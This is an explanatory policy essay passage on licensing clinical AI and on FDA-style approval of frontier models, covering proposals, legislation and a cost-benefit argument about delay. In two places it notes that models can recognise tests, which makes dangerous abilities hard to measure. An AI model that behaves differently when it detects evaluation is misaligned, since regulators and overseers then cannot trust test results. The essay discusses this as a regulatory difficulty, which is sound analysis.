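Some health-policy researchers would go further than the FDA and license AI to practise medicine. Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed this in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a version for systems that work without direct supervision.

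| | FDA discussion paper | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Benchmarks chosen by use and risk | "National board examinations" for AI | At least the median human score on all three US licensing exams, plus relevant specialty exams |
| Supervised practice | One of five kinds of clinical confirmation | Pilot in accredited centres | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
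| Permission | Sale for an intended use | Named functions, patients and degree of independence | A defined scope in a particular setting |
| Renewal | Monitoring, details undecided | Benchmarks every year | Every one or two years |
| Who decides | FDA | FDA, state medical boards and a federal licensing board | A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight |

In some ways, licensing suits general-purpose models better than drug approval does. A licence limits what its holder may do, lasts for a fixed time and allows a range of tasks without a trial of each one. Bressman and colleagues would also have each hospital decide which functions to allow, as it does for surgeons, and would shift liability towards developers as systems become more independent. Bergman wants every hospital to test systems on its own patients, citing Epic's sepsis model as the reason.

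Exams are the weak point in applying medical-style approval to language models. A medical student's exam results are informative because the student has also spent years with patients, and people who can answer hard questions about chest pain can nearly always do easier things, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood. Nobody has established the same link for language models, and in the Oxford study exam scores did not predict how well people fared when using the models. The supervised period would therefore have to supply most of the evidence. It would also have to be much longer than a doctor's, because a doctor sees a few thousand patients a year, while a licensed model could see millions and repeat the same mistake with all of them.

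Utah has begun a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic prescribes some drugs. According to Penn LDI, the state and the company argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that current law is unsettled at best.

### Four conditions for approving frontier models

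All of these schemes cover products with a medical use, but some people want FDA-style rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their use. Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's method *approval regulation*, in which a regulator requires tests and can refuse a product based on the results. Both parts are necessary, because regulators without the power to refuse have little control over how companies test. Drug companies also regularly submit new drugs, so they have a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the FDA. An AI developer that releases several models a year would have the same reason to stay on good terms with its regulator.

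Carpenter and Ezell argue that medical-style approval works for drugs because of conditions that may not hold for AI. One is that regulators can identify the product. A set of model weights is in one sense easier to identify than a drug, because a computer can confirm that two copies match exactly. But further training, or software that lets the model act on its own, can change the risk without anyone building a new model. Regulators can pool reports from thousands of people with the same hip implant, but not so easily from thousands of people using differently modified chatbots. This condition now holds fairly well for models a company runs on its own computers, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter after approval.

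Risks also have to be measurable, as liver damage from drugs is, and this is the condition furthest from being met. Carpenter and Ezell use the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which has known odds, and uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a probability. Evaluators have become better at measuring some dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, but these measurements don't show how often intruders will use a model or how much damage they will do. For harms that a model might cause by itself, it is doubtful that evaluators can measure even its abilities, because models can recognise tests.

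Regulators must also be able to see the testing. A company that wants to try a new drug on people has to notify the FDA first, and hospitals and ethics committees are involved, so a bad trial is hard to hide. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers and publish only the favorable results. Officials know much more than they did when Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models by agreement with developers, and California has required the largest developers to publish safety assessments since January 2026. In the EU, makers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and report serious incidents. But officials still mostly see what companies choose to record. Carpenter and Ezell also note that a failed drug on a shelf is harmless, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model. A regulator that waits until release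 may therefore be too late.

Finally, regulators have to be able to enforce a refusal. In medicine, insurers pay only for recognised products, and police and customs officers pursue illegal ones. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so cloud companies and chip owners could help detect unreported projects. A developer can also switch off a model it hosts for every user at once, which is more effective than any drug recall. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, and an American refusal would not stop a foreign developer from publishing one. Enforcement is therefore feasible against a few large domestic companies but weak against other developers.

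Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. Drug regulation created some of the conditions that drug approval depends on, for example by making companies register experimental compounds and employ staff to deal with the FDA. A licensing law for AI could similarly establish testing and record-keeping, but it couldn't by itself produce a reliable measure of dangers that nobody has yet seen.

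### Washington's measures in late 2026

A 2026 White House executive order set out voluntary federal review, before release, of "covered frontier models" that affect national security. It isn't approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's terms, because developers can decline the review and, as of early December 2026, the federal government had no power to refuse a frontier model. Bergman told Penn LDI that the order seems to be mainly a national security instrument and reviews the wrong thing for medicine, because it covers the model, while the clinical risk lies in how someone deploys it. Bressman saw the order as a sign that an administration previously set on deregulation was changing its attitude.

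*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress that would add the missing power by setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the FDA's system because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could let regulators see the testing. Congress has passed none of the three.

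### For and against an FDA for AI

In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, describes what AI policy could learn from drug regulation. It values the FDA partly for the information that regulation produces. Companies run and submit studies that they would never have paid for otherwise, and doctors can read the results on the label. The institute also points out that drug companies have to show that their products work for something, while AI companies seldom have to. The effectiveness requirement carries over well to a hospital product, which has a specific intended benefit, but poorly to a model that people use for many different purposes.

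The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long argued that FDA officials have a reason to approve drugs too slowly. The victims of a harmful drug are visible and officials get the blame for approving it, while people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have helped them. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But the example also supports caution, because practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

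Libertarian critics of approval for AI would rely instead on companies' own standards and on lawsuits. Carpenter and Ezell reply that drugs are subject to both approval and lawsuits, so a country doesn't have to choose between them. Lawsuits also deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. A developer worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for only 1% of it.

The argument about delay is harder to answer, and it can be put as a comparison. Let *b* be the number of lives a model would save each month and *t* the months that approval takes. Let *q* be the chance that the model is catastrophically dangerous, *H* the deaths if it is, and *s* the chance that the tests reveal the danger. Approval saves more lives than it costs if

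*qsH* > *bt*

Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a month and approval takes six months, so 6,000 people die because of the delay. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that it causes a disaster killing a million people. If the tests would reveal the danger half the time, approval saves 10,000 lives on average and is worth the delay. If they would reveal it only one time in ten, approval saves 2,000 lives on average, fewer than are lost to the delay.

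All these numbers are invented. Disagreements about an FDA for AI are mostly about *q* and *b*, but *s* matters just as much, and it may be very low for a model that can recognise tests. Better ways of inspecting models would therefore strengthen the case for approval even if nobody changed their mind about the danger. A regulator can also shorten *t* by starting its tests during training rather than after it.

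Industry concentration is also a difficulty for both sides. Critics fear that only the largest companies could afford approval, while Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may be workable only where there are few companies to watch. If both are right, a regulator that kept the market open to many small developers would find it harder to monitor them.
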